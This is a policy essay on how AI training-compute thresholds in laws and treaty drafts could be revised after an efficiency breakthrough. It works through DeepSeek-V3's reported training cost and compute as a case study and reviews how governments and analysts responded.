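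Legislators can use the urgency route on almost any subject and don't have to wait for the department. But SB 53 doesn't require the department to report early if something dramatic happens between assessments. Legislators who wanted to act in March would therefore have to rely on the January report or find their own experts.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, was much more flexible. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP and required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions as needed. The secretary had to consult other departments but didn't need a vote in Congress or have to observe a waiting period. The order depended only on a president's signature, which made the threshold quick to adjust but also let President Trump revoke the order on his first day in office in January 2025. A newer proposal for a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP is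 in dispute.

### Annual conferences and emergency powers in the treaty proposals

Under Miotti's proposed treaty, the parties would hold a conference in Geneva to review the cap one year after the treaty takes effect, then meet at least once a year. They could meet more often, but the article on revisions doesn't specify who could call an extra meeting, what majority could lower the cap, or when a new cap would become binding. The treaty also provides for an international agency that would adjust the thresholds, but it only commits the parties to negotiate in good faith about creating one. Until they did, any change would have to come from a conference.

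The treaty also has emergency provisions, but they concern training runs and finished models. Each country must prepare and regularly test plans for halting dangerous AI development, for example by stopping a run as it crosses the cap or cutting off access to a model. A country could probably use such a plan against a run below the cap, because the treaty bans human-level AI and other highly dangerous systems regardless of compute. But it would first have to decide that the run was dangerous, a judgement that a compute cap is meant to make unnecessary.

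Al Ramiah and colleagues say more about how to choose a new threshold than about how quickly to adopt it. They propose that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits. The panel could adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This would tie revisions to evidence as well as to a regular schedule, but in their discussion of thresholds they do not specify how often the panel would meet, set a deadline for its decisions or propose an emergency power.

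*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* plans for sudden change more directly. It argues that steady threefold progress each year would give plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, but a jump like the transformer might give very little. It makes a Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, responsible for the thresholds. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, oversees this body. Under the ordinary procedure, the Director-General proposes a change and either country can veto it.

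If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring, and the limits on research. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, which requires both countries to agree. Under the EU's urgency procedure, by contrast, a measure stays in force unless someone objects.

MIRI included the check because overzealous officials might otherwise impose misguided restrictions. A general clause in the draft lets each Council member veto the technical body's decisions, but it isn't clear whether a member could use it to cancel an emergency change before the 30 days are over. It also isn't clear whether the Director-General could issue the same order again on day 31. Negotiators would probably want to settle both points, since they determine whether the emergency power lasts for a day,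 a month or indefinitely.

A separate rule in the draft makes it less urgent to change the threshold. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so developers couldn't legally use a new method at that scale until the technical body had added it. The immediate danger would come from smaller runs, which need no approval. After a tenfold efficiency gain, a run just under 10^22 FLOP could produce a model that used to take almost 10^23 FLOP.

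The Director-General might therefore want to lower the monitoring threshold to 10^21 FLOP on the first day. Enforcing the new threshold would take much longer. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to stay outside monitored facilities. At its rated speed, such a cluster performs 10^21 FLOP in about 18 hours. The limit on cluster size would therefore have to be lowered too, and governments would have to find clusters they could previously ignore. When the agreement first takes effect, governments get 120 days, four times as long as an emergency change lasts, to locate the larger clusters and move them into declared facilities.

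### A breakthrough announced the day after a review

Suppose the scheduled reviews all take place on 1 January 2027 and leave the thresholds unchanged. The next day, a developer announces a tenfold efficiency gain. For comparison, suppose also that both treaty drafts are in force. The Commission starts work immediately and takes two months to draft a delegated act, consult experts and translate the text, which would be fast by its recent record.

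| Instrument | Next scheduled review | When a new number could take effect |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | 1 January 2030 | 2 January 2027, lapsing around 1 February unless the US and China approve |
| EU AI Act | No date set in Article 51 | Early June 2027, or early September if Parliament or the Council extends the period; from March if both waive it |
| Miotti's treaty | By 1 January 2028 | Some time after that conference, unless the parties agree to meet sooner |
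| California's SB 53 | By 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 if legislators wait for the next assessment; 1 January 2028 if they pass an ordinary law in 2027; earlier with an urgency law |

The revoked federal order and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues give no dates from which to calculate how long a change to the threshold would take. Under the order, though, the Secretary of Commerce could have started work on a change the same day.

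The slowest route is in California, if legislators wait for the next yearly assessment and then pass an ordinary law. That takes two years, and ordinary progress at threefold a year would make the gap nine times larger in that time. California also has one of the fastest routes, which could take weeks if two-thirds of each house already support the change. The yearly assessment may delay a change if legislators treat it as a reason to wait.

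SB 53, Miotti's treaty and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues all lack an out-of-cycle review. The omission matters most in Miotti's treaty, where an early change would require enough governments to agree to meet and then to agree on a number. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can begin a revision at any time, so it doesn't need a special procedure to start one. But it also has no deadline for starting, so the Commission could keep studying the evidence if it were unsure.

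MIRI's proposed agreement would change the threshold soonest, but the United States and China would then have about a month to agree that the efficiency gain was real and justified the lower threshold. If either government doubted the developer's figures, or wanted its own companies to use the method, it could withhold approval and the old threshold would return.

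## Checking a claimed breakthrough: DeepSeek-V3's reported training cost

If two governments have a month to agree that an efficiency gain is real, their decision depends heavily on how much of the developer's claim outsiders can check in that time. DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this language model on 26 December 2024 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million, very low for a model that competed with the best American ones. The company also published the model's parameters and a detailed technical report, so outsiders could check most of the figures within weeks.

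A reviewer can check such a claim in six steps:

1. Find out what the reported cost covers.
2. Convert it into training compute, and check the result against the hardware.
3. Separate the methods that save computation from those that only save money or time.
4. Compare the model with earlier ones of similar capability, and with the expected trend.
5. Estimate how much compute another developer would need to repeat the result.
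6. Test the method itself in small training runs.

### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours and the later stages took the other 124,000. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules.

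The $2 price per GPU-hour is an assumption. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a range of $1.50 to $3 for similar Chinese training runs. At those prices, V3 would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million for the same amount of computation. A threshold reviewer should therefore start from the GPU-hours and treat the dollar figure as a rough guide.

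DeepSeek says in its report that the total leaves out earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that much of the public reaction missed this caveat. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of building other models whose output V3 learned from. DeepSeek used its R1 series of reasoning models to improve V3's reasoning, and V3's training data also contained "a significant number" of responses from OpenAI's models, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. DeepSeek described those responses as an incidental result of collecting text from the web.

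The European Commission's counting rules would allow most of these omissions. But they count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so a European reviewer would want to know how much compute DeepSeek's other models used to generate text for V3.

### From chip time to operations

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual shortcut gives

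6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute is a third of the EU's threshold, a thirtieth of California's and 3.3 times MIRI's proposed cap. A reviewer who used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that V3 was far above the EU threshold.

A later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), allows a second estimate. It reports 250 billion operations per token for training. The shortcut gives a lower figure, 222 billion, probably because it ignores operations in the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the higher figure comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

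The hardware figures agree with this. Zhao and colleagues report that a cluster of 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.664 million DeepSeek had reported for pretraining. Zhao and colleagues also report that each chip averaged 385 trillion useful operations per second, by the stricter of two ways of counting. Over 2.664 million hours, that is again 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

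A reviewer should also ask whether the chips could plausibly have run at that speed. That speed is 39% of the H800's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38% to 43% for Meta's largest Llama model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives only 23% for V3, mainly because it divides by the chip's higher peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which V3 used for much of its training. Anyone comparing such percentages has to check which peak each one uses.

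Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had underreported its training cost. It was more puzzled that training had cost so much, which it attributed to communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over many chips, so each token's intermediate results had to travel to eight experts in each of 58 layers. If all this data had gone over the network between servers, a single set of transfers would have taken about 11 days, and training needs several sets. DeepSeek reduced the delay by computing while data was in transit and by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers.

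Nearly all these figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other. The company also had a motive to look efficient, since, as Interconnects notes, doing more with less is an attractive story for a Chinese company short of chips. But the report would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the legal position. Anyone can count the parameters, because DeepSeek published them. The token count comes only from DeepSeek, but V3 would have needed 45 trillion tokens, three times the reported number, to reach the EU's threshold, and fewer than 4.5 trillion to come in under MIRI's cap.

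The reported pretraining GPU-hours are also hard to reconcile with 10^25 FLOP. Each chip would have had to run 2.7 times as fast as DeepSeek reported, which is above the H800's 16-bit peak. To hide a run of that size, DeepSeek would therefore have had to falsify both the token count and the hours. A government could check a data centre's records for this, but Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so there may be no independent cloud provider to ask.

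### Which methods saved computation

DeepSeek combined several methods, and a dollar figure doesn't separate their effects. A threshold in FLOP needs to change only if a method reduces the number of operations required for a given capability, and some of DeepSeek's best-known methods save other resources instead.

The mixture-of-experts design clearly reduces operations. For each token, V3 uses one expert shared by all tokens and eight of 256 specialised ones. Zhao and colleagues compare its 250 billion operations per token with the figures for two dense models, which use every parameter on every token: 394 billion for a model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The models also differ in their data and performance, so the tenfold difference from Llama does not measure how efficient the design is. To isolate the design's contribution, someone would have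 to train a dense model on V3's data until it performed as well as V3, which would be very expensive.

Compressed attention, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention, mainly saves memory when people use the model. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The effect on training is less clear. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that a related memory-saving method brought essentially no gain in training efficiency. In DeepSeek's own earlier tests, compressed attention outperformed the alternatives, but Epoch AI wasn't sure how far to trust those results.

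With 8-bit arithmetic, chips store and multiply numbers in half the usual space. In DeepSeek's tests on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%. It can make a chip up to twice as fast, but Interconnects predicts a smaller gain in practice because only part of the calculation uses 8 bits. An 8-bit multiplication still counts as one operation, so the method lowers the cost of training without lowering training compute. The gain in speed is also hard to see in the results, because Meta's chips performed 380 to 430 trillion operations per second with 16-bit arithmetic, about the same as DeepSeek's. The faster arithmetic may have done little more than offset the time V3 lost to communication.

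With multi-token prediction, the model learns to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one. Patel and colleagues credit it with better performance for less compute, but they don't say how much. The 1.8-fold speedup that Zhao and colleagues measured applies to generating text with the finished model, not to training it.

The remaining factor, the training data, may have mattered a great deal. DeepSeek called its 14.8 trillion tokens high-quality but, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, didn't otherwise document them. If V3 owes much of its performance to text written by stronger models, the gain, like that from distillation, mainly helps developers who are catching up with those models.

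Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much each method contributed, and Interconnects calls it debatable which mattered most. DeepSeek may not know either. According to Zhao and colleagues, it tested each method on small models and then combined them in one full-size run, because testing them separately at full size would have cost too much. A reviewer can therefore estimate the combined gain, but probably can't tell which methods would carry over to another developer's model.

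### Eleven times less than Llama

Comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, made V3 look like a breakthrough. V3 performed better on many difficult tests.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2024 | December 2024 | |
| Parameters active on each token | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million | 11.1 |
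| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 11.6 |

At threefold yearly progress, five months should bring a gain of about 1.6 times. V3 was more than seven times ahead of that. Even the highest published estimate of the trend, 60-fold a year, implies a gain of only 5.5 times over the same period. A reviewer using only this comparison would have declared a breakthrough under any published baseline.

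But Llama is a poor baseline. Meta deliberately kept to a conventional dense design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says the architecture hardly differs from earlier Llama models' and attributes the improvement mainly to better data and larger training runs. DeepSeek had already used both mixture of experts and compressed attention in DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, two months before Llama 3.1. The elevenfold gap therefore includes earlier DeepSeek progress that Meta had chosen not to use, and dividing all of it by five months makes the pace look much faster than it was.

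GPT-4 is a fairer starting point because it was an early model that was efficient for its time. OpenAI released it in March 2023, 21 months before V3, and outside estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows the predicted cost of training a model of GPT-4's level in December 2024 under different trends, using the price DeepSeek paid per operation.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Predicted training compute | Predicted cost |
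|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP | $5 million |
| 4 times | 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $3 million |
| 10 times | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $0.6 million |

V3 was better than GPT-4. Patel and colleagues report that it beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, though they add that GPT-4o was already old by the standards of the field. If V3 had only matched GPT-4, it would have been unremarkable, and would have used nearly twice the compute predicted by a trend of fourfold efficiency gains a year. How far V3 was ahead of the trend depends on how much compute GPT-4's methods would have needed to reach the same performance, which nobody has measured. If they would have needed 10^26 FLOP, five times what GPT-4 used, the threefold trend predicts 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for December 2024, which is 4.4 times what V3 used. The tenfold trend predicts 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put V3 behind the trend because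 it used more.

Experts disagreed about whether V3 was ahead of the leading American companies. Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek trailed them by about six months in efficiency. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had found improvements the leading labs had not, and was the first to offer this level of capability at this cost. The disagreement can't be settled because the American companies didn't publish their training compute or methods. If Epoch AI was right, methods this efficient had already been in use for months and V3 only made them visible. A threshold that V3 showed to be too high would then have been too high since mid-2024.

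*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes a more sceptical view of the trend, estimating that improvements to learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer, add up to perhaps tenfold. If so, DeepSeek can hardly have found another elevenfold improvement in five months, and most of the gap must come from better data and Meta's conservative design.

V3's efficiency may come from several smaller gains rather than one large discovery. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that leading companies regularly find small gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes medium ones of about 2 times and, occasionally, very large ones of about 10 times. Three medium gains and two small ones multiply to about 11.5 times if they don't overlap. One large discovery and five smaller ones would affect the threshold in the same way, as long as other developers get all five at once. The distinction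 matters more for how soon to expect the next jump, because a company can combine modest gains more predictably than it can make a rare discovery.

On this evidence, a reviewer in January 2025 could have accepted the figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and rejected the elevenfold gain. I think an estimate anywhere between no gain beyond the trend and a gain of about four times is defensible.

 The upper end of that range depends on the guess about GPT-4's methods, so it could move once someone measures how V3's performance compares.

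### The final run, the whole programme and the next developer

Public debate about V3 mixed up three quantities: the cost of the final training run, the cost of the research programme behind it, and the compute someone else would need to repeat the result. People who thought they disagreed about DeepSeek's honesty were often talking about different quantities.

The $5.576 million covers only the final training run, and estimates for the whole programme are far higher. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's spending at about $1.6 billion for servers and another $944 million to operate them. They believed it had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that spun DeepSeek off in 2023. Interconnects estimated the cost of a year's operations at closer to $500 million.

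These figures don't contradict DeepSeek's. Training V3 used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the supposed fleet, for less than two months, and the rest were available for trading, research, other models and serving users. Calling $1.6 billion the cost of V3 would be as misleading as calling $5.576 million the cost of developing it.

Interconnects guesses that pretraining experiments for V3 took two to four times the compute of the final run. That would add 6.6 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to about the EU's threshold or past it. If that guess is right, V3 counts as only a third of the threshold because the Commission decided to leave exploratory research out.

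Other companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. If V3's final run took a share in that range, the research compute behind the model cost between $25 million and $58 million. These percentages are shares of spending, but experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations.

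The third quantity is the most important for a revision. A threshold applies to the final run, but regulators need to know how much compute the next developer's final run will need now that the method is public. DeepSeek ran experiments that failed, and a competitor that reads the report can skip many of them. In principle the next run needs no more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and less if the competitor improves on the method.

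It is less certain how quickly competitors can match DeepSeek's efficiency. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy its published improvements almost immediately. Interconnects predicted that others would need a few years to train a model like V3 for about $5.5 million, because DeepSeek had not released its training data or full code and competitors would have to work out the missing parts. Both could be right, since a leading lab already has staff and data that a newcomer lacks. The faster estimate is the safer one to use when setting a cap.

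Reviewers also need to match the compute to the right model. Much of the excitement in January 2025 was about DeepSeek-R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimated that the main stage of this training took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP and that the extra training cost about $1 million in all. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, TechSpot reported. Either figure has to be added to the cost of V3. DeepSeek thus turned an ordinary chatbot into a leading reasoning model with about a fifth more compute, which did not bring the total near the EU's threshold.

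### Testing the method in small runs

Published figures can show that a claim is plausible, but a reviewer who has the method can also test it. The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more compute a model would need to reach the same loss without the new method. Josephson and his colleagues measured it on a model of about 165 million parameters, a scaled-down version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Three established improvements together gave a gain of about 3.5 times.

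Such tests are cheap given the importance of the decision that depends on them. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $17,000 at DeepSeek's price per operation. A regulator could train one model with the new method and one without at each of 10^21, 3 × 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP for a little under $50,000. All six runs would take between three and four days on 256 chips at V3's speed. Small runs are usually less efficient and some would fail, so the real cost might be several times higher, and engineers would need time to get the method working. Even so, a prepared team could probably have results within a month.

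Extrapolating to large runs is harder. When Meta's engineers planned Llama 3.1 405B, they trained small models with budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and used them, together with older Llama models, to predict the large model's score on a science test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the forecast was only slightly too low, despite extrapolating over four orders of magnitude. But Meta was scaling up a design it knew well, and a new method might not scale in the same way.

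Josephson found that the largest gains in the history of language models came from methods that do little at small scale, and he includes V3's most important methods among them. A weak result in small runs therefore wouldn't refute a developer's claim, though a clear gain would support it. This hardly matters for a threshold near 10^22 FLOP, because the test runs are about as large as the runs the rule covers. At 10^25 FLOP, direct evidence would require a run a thousand times larger than the regulator's biggest test, costing about $17 million.

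## How governments, companies and analysts responded to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 and its technical report on 26 December 2024, but the model took about a month to become news. Nvidia's share price fell 17% on 27 January 2025, 32 days after the release, and by then most of the attention was on a different model, R1. A prepared team could have tested DeepSeek's methods in about that time.

### From the V3 report to the market fall

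Specialists noticed V3 at once. According to *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe* (2025), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, V3 had AI developers' attention before the end of 2024. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (29 January 2025), Amodei called V3 the real innovation and wrote that Anthropic had taken notice when it came out. Patel and colleagues, who had been writing about DeepSeek for months, add that compressed attention, already part of V2, had interested many of the leading American labs.

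Politicians and investors took longer to respond. On 13 January the US Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion Framework, which aimed to control the spread of advanced AI around the world. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, hours before Donald Trump's inauguration (Rinehart, 2025, *AI's Emerging Paradox*). *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes American policy as swinging within that week from extreme confidence to self-doubt. DeepSeek's app then reached the top of Apple's App Store, NBC DFW reported, and on 27 January investors sold Nvidia shares because they feared that AI would need fewer of its chips. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, records comparisons with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957.

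In the 32 days between the report and the market fall, a developer with about 3,500 chips of the same type could have repeated V3's pretraining, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours. A competitor would have needed extra time to get the methods working. Even so, a regulator that waited for public alarm might have begun its review only weeks before the first copies were ready.

Public attention to DeepSeek also had causes that had little to do with training efficiency. Amodei and Bruegel both attribute part of R1's popularity to its showing users its reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 did not do. Patel and colleagues point to a Google reasoning model, released a month before R1, that cost less to use and scored higher on the three benchmarks Google reported, but drew none of the excitement. In their view, the world noticed DeepSeek because it was Chinese. A similar gain at a familiar company might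 not make headlines.

Nvidia's share price wasn't a good measure of the efficiency gain either, because it depends on how many chips customers will buy, and cheaper training can increase that number. By 31 January, Patel and colleagues were reporting that demand for DeepSeek's models had affected H100 prices.

Some of the confusion about costs outlasted the panic, and an official who waited for commentators to agree on the facts could have waited more than a year. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still gives "under $6 million" as the training cost of R1, though DeepSeek had reported that figure for V3. Bruegel mistakenly takes DeepSeek's low-cost claim to cover only R1's fine-tuning.

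### On trend or a breakthrough

Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, from early February 2025, gives the simplest argument that nothing unusual had happened. It assumes that better algorithms halve the cost of training every eight months and that hardware also gets cheaper. On those assumptions, a GPT-4-level model should by then have cost about $3 million to train. V3 cost nearly twice that, but it was a better model than GPT-4.

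Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. He reasoned that if costs fall fourfold a year, a model as good as those two should cost three to four times less to train after about a year. He judged V3 to be worse than both, by a margin equivalent to about a twofold difference in training cost, so an eightfold saving would have been normal. He put Sonnet's training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. Eight times V3's reported cost is $45 million, so by this reasoning V3 was ahead of the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that.

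The result depends on the dates, however. Amodei also says that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. On a fourfold yearly trend, costs would fall only 2.2 to 3.2 times over that period, or 4.5 to 6.3 times with his factor of two. V3 would then be ahead of the trend if Sonnet had cost more than $25 million to $35 million, and "a few tens of millions" could be above or below that. The factor of two is also his own judgement, and DeepSeek competes with his company. His argument makes an elevenfold breakthrough implausible but does not rule out a modest one.

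Bruegel reached the same verdict, but it used Amodei's figures, so this is hardly independent confirmation. It says Amodei argued that DeepSeek had cut training costs eightfold, divides by his factor of two, and gets a net gain of four, which is exactly on trend. Amodei had actually given eightfold as the saving to expect from the trend, and he thought V3 had probably fallen short of it. Bruegel has a better argument about where the methods came from. Mixture of experts dates from 1991, and OpenAI had been training reasoning models in secret before DeepSeek openly explained how to do it.

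If the gain was on trend, it needed no emergency procedure, but it still mattered for thresholds. Both sides of this dispute accepted that training a model at or above GPT-4's level now took far less than 10^25 FLOP.

### What DeepSeek implied for limits on compute

Much of the debate was about American controls on chip exports, which limit how much computing power China can buy. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them better. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* goes further, arguing that DeepSeek proved efficiency could substitute for raw compute. It adds that Chinese models now cost between a sixth and a tenth as much to operate as comparable American ones, but this is the cost of using a model, not training it.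 Two of the four methods the paper credits, compressed attention and 8-bit arithmetic, probably did little to reduce V3's training compute.

Defenders of the controls replied that it was too early to call them ineffective. Heim and Huang argued that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published by The Wire China, explains that the Commerce Department restricted chips in October 2022 and realised within a month that the H800 escaped the rules, but didn't ban it until October 2023. If the department had acted faster, DeepSeek might have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. If training had slowed in proportion, V3's 54-day pretraining run would have taken about a year on the same number of chips.

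The H800 rule limited chips, not training runs, but it is a useful precedent for an emergency revision. Officials took about eleven months to move a technical limit they knew was in the wrong place. Amodei thinks DeepSeek's H800s probably shipped before the ban.

Amodei also doubts that scarcity drove DeepSeek's innovations. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He thinks export controls were never going to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, worth about $1 billion, but could stop China from getting millions.

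Others argued that efficiency made compute more valuable. Just Security cited the performance effect, since companies with huge clusters can use DeepSeek's methods too. Reasoning models also improve the longer they work on a problem, so chips matter after training. Amodei expected companies to put every saving into smarter models and keep increasing their budgets. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, predicted that Chinese models would catch up on benchmarks while the United States kept its lead in total computing capacity.

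Later events have supported this view as far as spending is concerned. The training compute of leading models has grown from GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP to roughly 10^27 FLOP.

Both arguments can be right about a threshold. A duty to notify at 10^25 FLOP still covers the leading developers, who use efficiency gains to train larger models, but it misses some of the developers behind them.

### What officials changed

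When Nvidia's shares fell, neither the US federal government nor the European Union had a training-compute threshold in operation. Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. The Secretary of Commerce could have lowered the order's reporting threshold during the 25 days between V3's release and the revocation. In the EU, the duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP didn't apply until 2 August 2025.

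The European Commission reconsidered its compute threshold. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an article from the law firm Pinsent Masons' publication Out-Law, reports a statement by the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who named two developments in early 2025. Many models had probably exceeded the threshold, and DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The first is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it. Regnier said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it, but he didn't say whether to raise or lower it. Out-Law suggested that an increase would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape.

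The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from about March 2025, also mentioned changing the compute threshold or adding others. It referred the classification of models to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The centre's pool of experts had started work in September 2024 (European Commission, 2025), so DeepSeek gave the Commission another reason to finish a review that was already under way.

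The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July, left the threshold of 10^25 FLOP unchanged but help explain what it is for. The Commission states that the level of capability it looks for moves with the most advanced models, which is how Heim and Koessler had read the Act. The fact that V3 matched older American models was therefore not in itself a reason to lower the threshold. R1 was a harder case because it matched o1, which was only a few months old.

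The Commission raised one threshold that summer, the compute figure that marks a model as general-purpose. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, records that the figure rose from a proposed 10^22 FLOP to 10^23. The Commission explained that its examples of models below 10^23 came from academic and non-profit researchers and weren't typical of the models the Act should cover. It made the change within 87 days of opening the consultation. Parliament and the Council had no veto because the number appears only in non-binding guidelines. The Commission can evidently revise a threshold in under three months when it doesn't need a delegated act.

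France, Germany and others continued to press for a change to the 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the classification. According to a statement among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties. They also wanted to allow emergency updates in very rare cases, which would take effect immediately but apply to the code, not the threshold. In October 2025, Erben, Negele and colleagues, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular reviews of the threshold and continuous assessment by regulators and experts.

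Governments acted more quickly on chips and personal data.

| Date | Action | Effect on training-compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | None |
| April 2025 | The US government required licences to sell H20s to China; in July it agreed to grant them | None |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Framework | Removed planned export controls on models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
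| September 2025 | California adopted SB 53 | Created a new threshold of 10^26 FLOP, thirty times V3's training compute |

The H20 licence requirement came closest to the tighter chip controls that Amodei and Just Security had asked for, but the government reversed it after about three months. Eight months after the news about DeepSeek, California's legislators still chose the compute threshold from the revoked federal order.

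### Whether an emergency cut would have helped

The best argument for cutting the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in early 2025 was R1, which fell below it despite being the kind of model that the Act's evaluation duties are for. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the French company Mistral's Large 2 as above the threshold, on Epoch AI's estimates. R1 performed about as well as o1, but CSIS's *DeepSeek* reports tests by the company Enkrypt in which R1 was 11 times more vulnerable than o1 to producing harmful content. European officials worried that other companies would skimp on safety to release similar models quickly.

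Covering R1 would have required lowering the threshold by a factor of only 2.6. The Commission treats everything a company builds on one large pretraining run as the same model, so R1 counts together with V3, at about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Training efficiency ordinarily improves threefold a year, enough to produce a change of that size in about ten months, and the threshold dated from 2023. A model like R1 would soon have fallen below it without any breakthrough, so the threshold was already due for a routine update.

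An emergency cut to the threshold would also have had almost no legal effect at the time. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gives providers of models that were on the market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply. That deadline is two and a half years after R1's release. The same dates would have applied if the Commission had designated R1 individually.

A hurried official could easily have chosen a much worse threshold. The usual comparison in January 2025 was with Llama 3.1 405B, which had used about eleven times as much compute. Dividing the existing threshold by eleven gives 9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the cap MIRI proposes for a ban and less than a quarter of the compute R1 required. A threshold that low would have extended the strictest duties to many developers far from the frontier.

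Lowering the threshold would also do little to catch part of R1's gain, which came from training after pretraining. A 2025 article by writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describes R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. This extra training raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%, and took about a fifth of the compute used for pretraining. According to the article, regulators could deal with better pretraining by updating thresholds periodically, but this is probably insufficient when later training adds so much. Bruegel mentions an even smaller case from February 2025, in which researchers fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 worked examples in seven hours. No workable threshold would catch a run that short by its compute alone.

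In hindsight, the Commission had good reason to reach a decision in its review in early 2025, but an emergency cut to the threshold would have been premature. It had no deadline for deciding, and Bertuzzi reported more than a year later that it still hadn't committed to a change.

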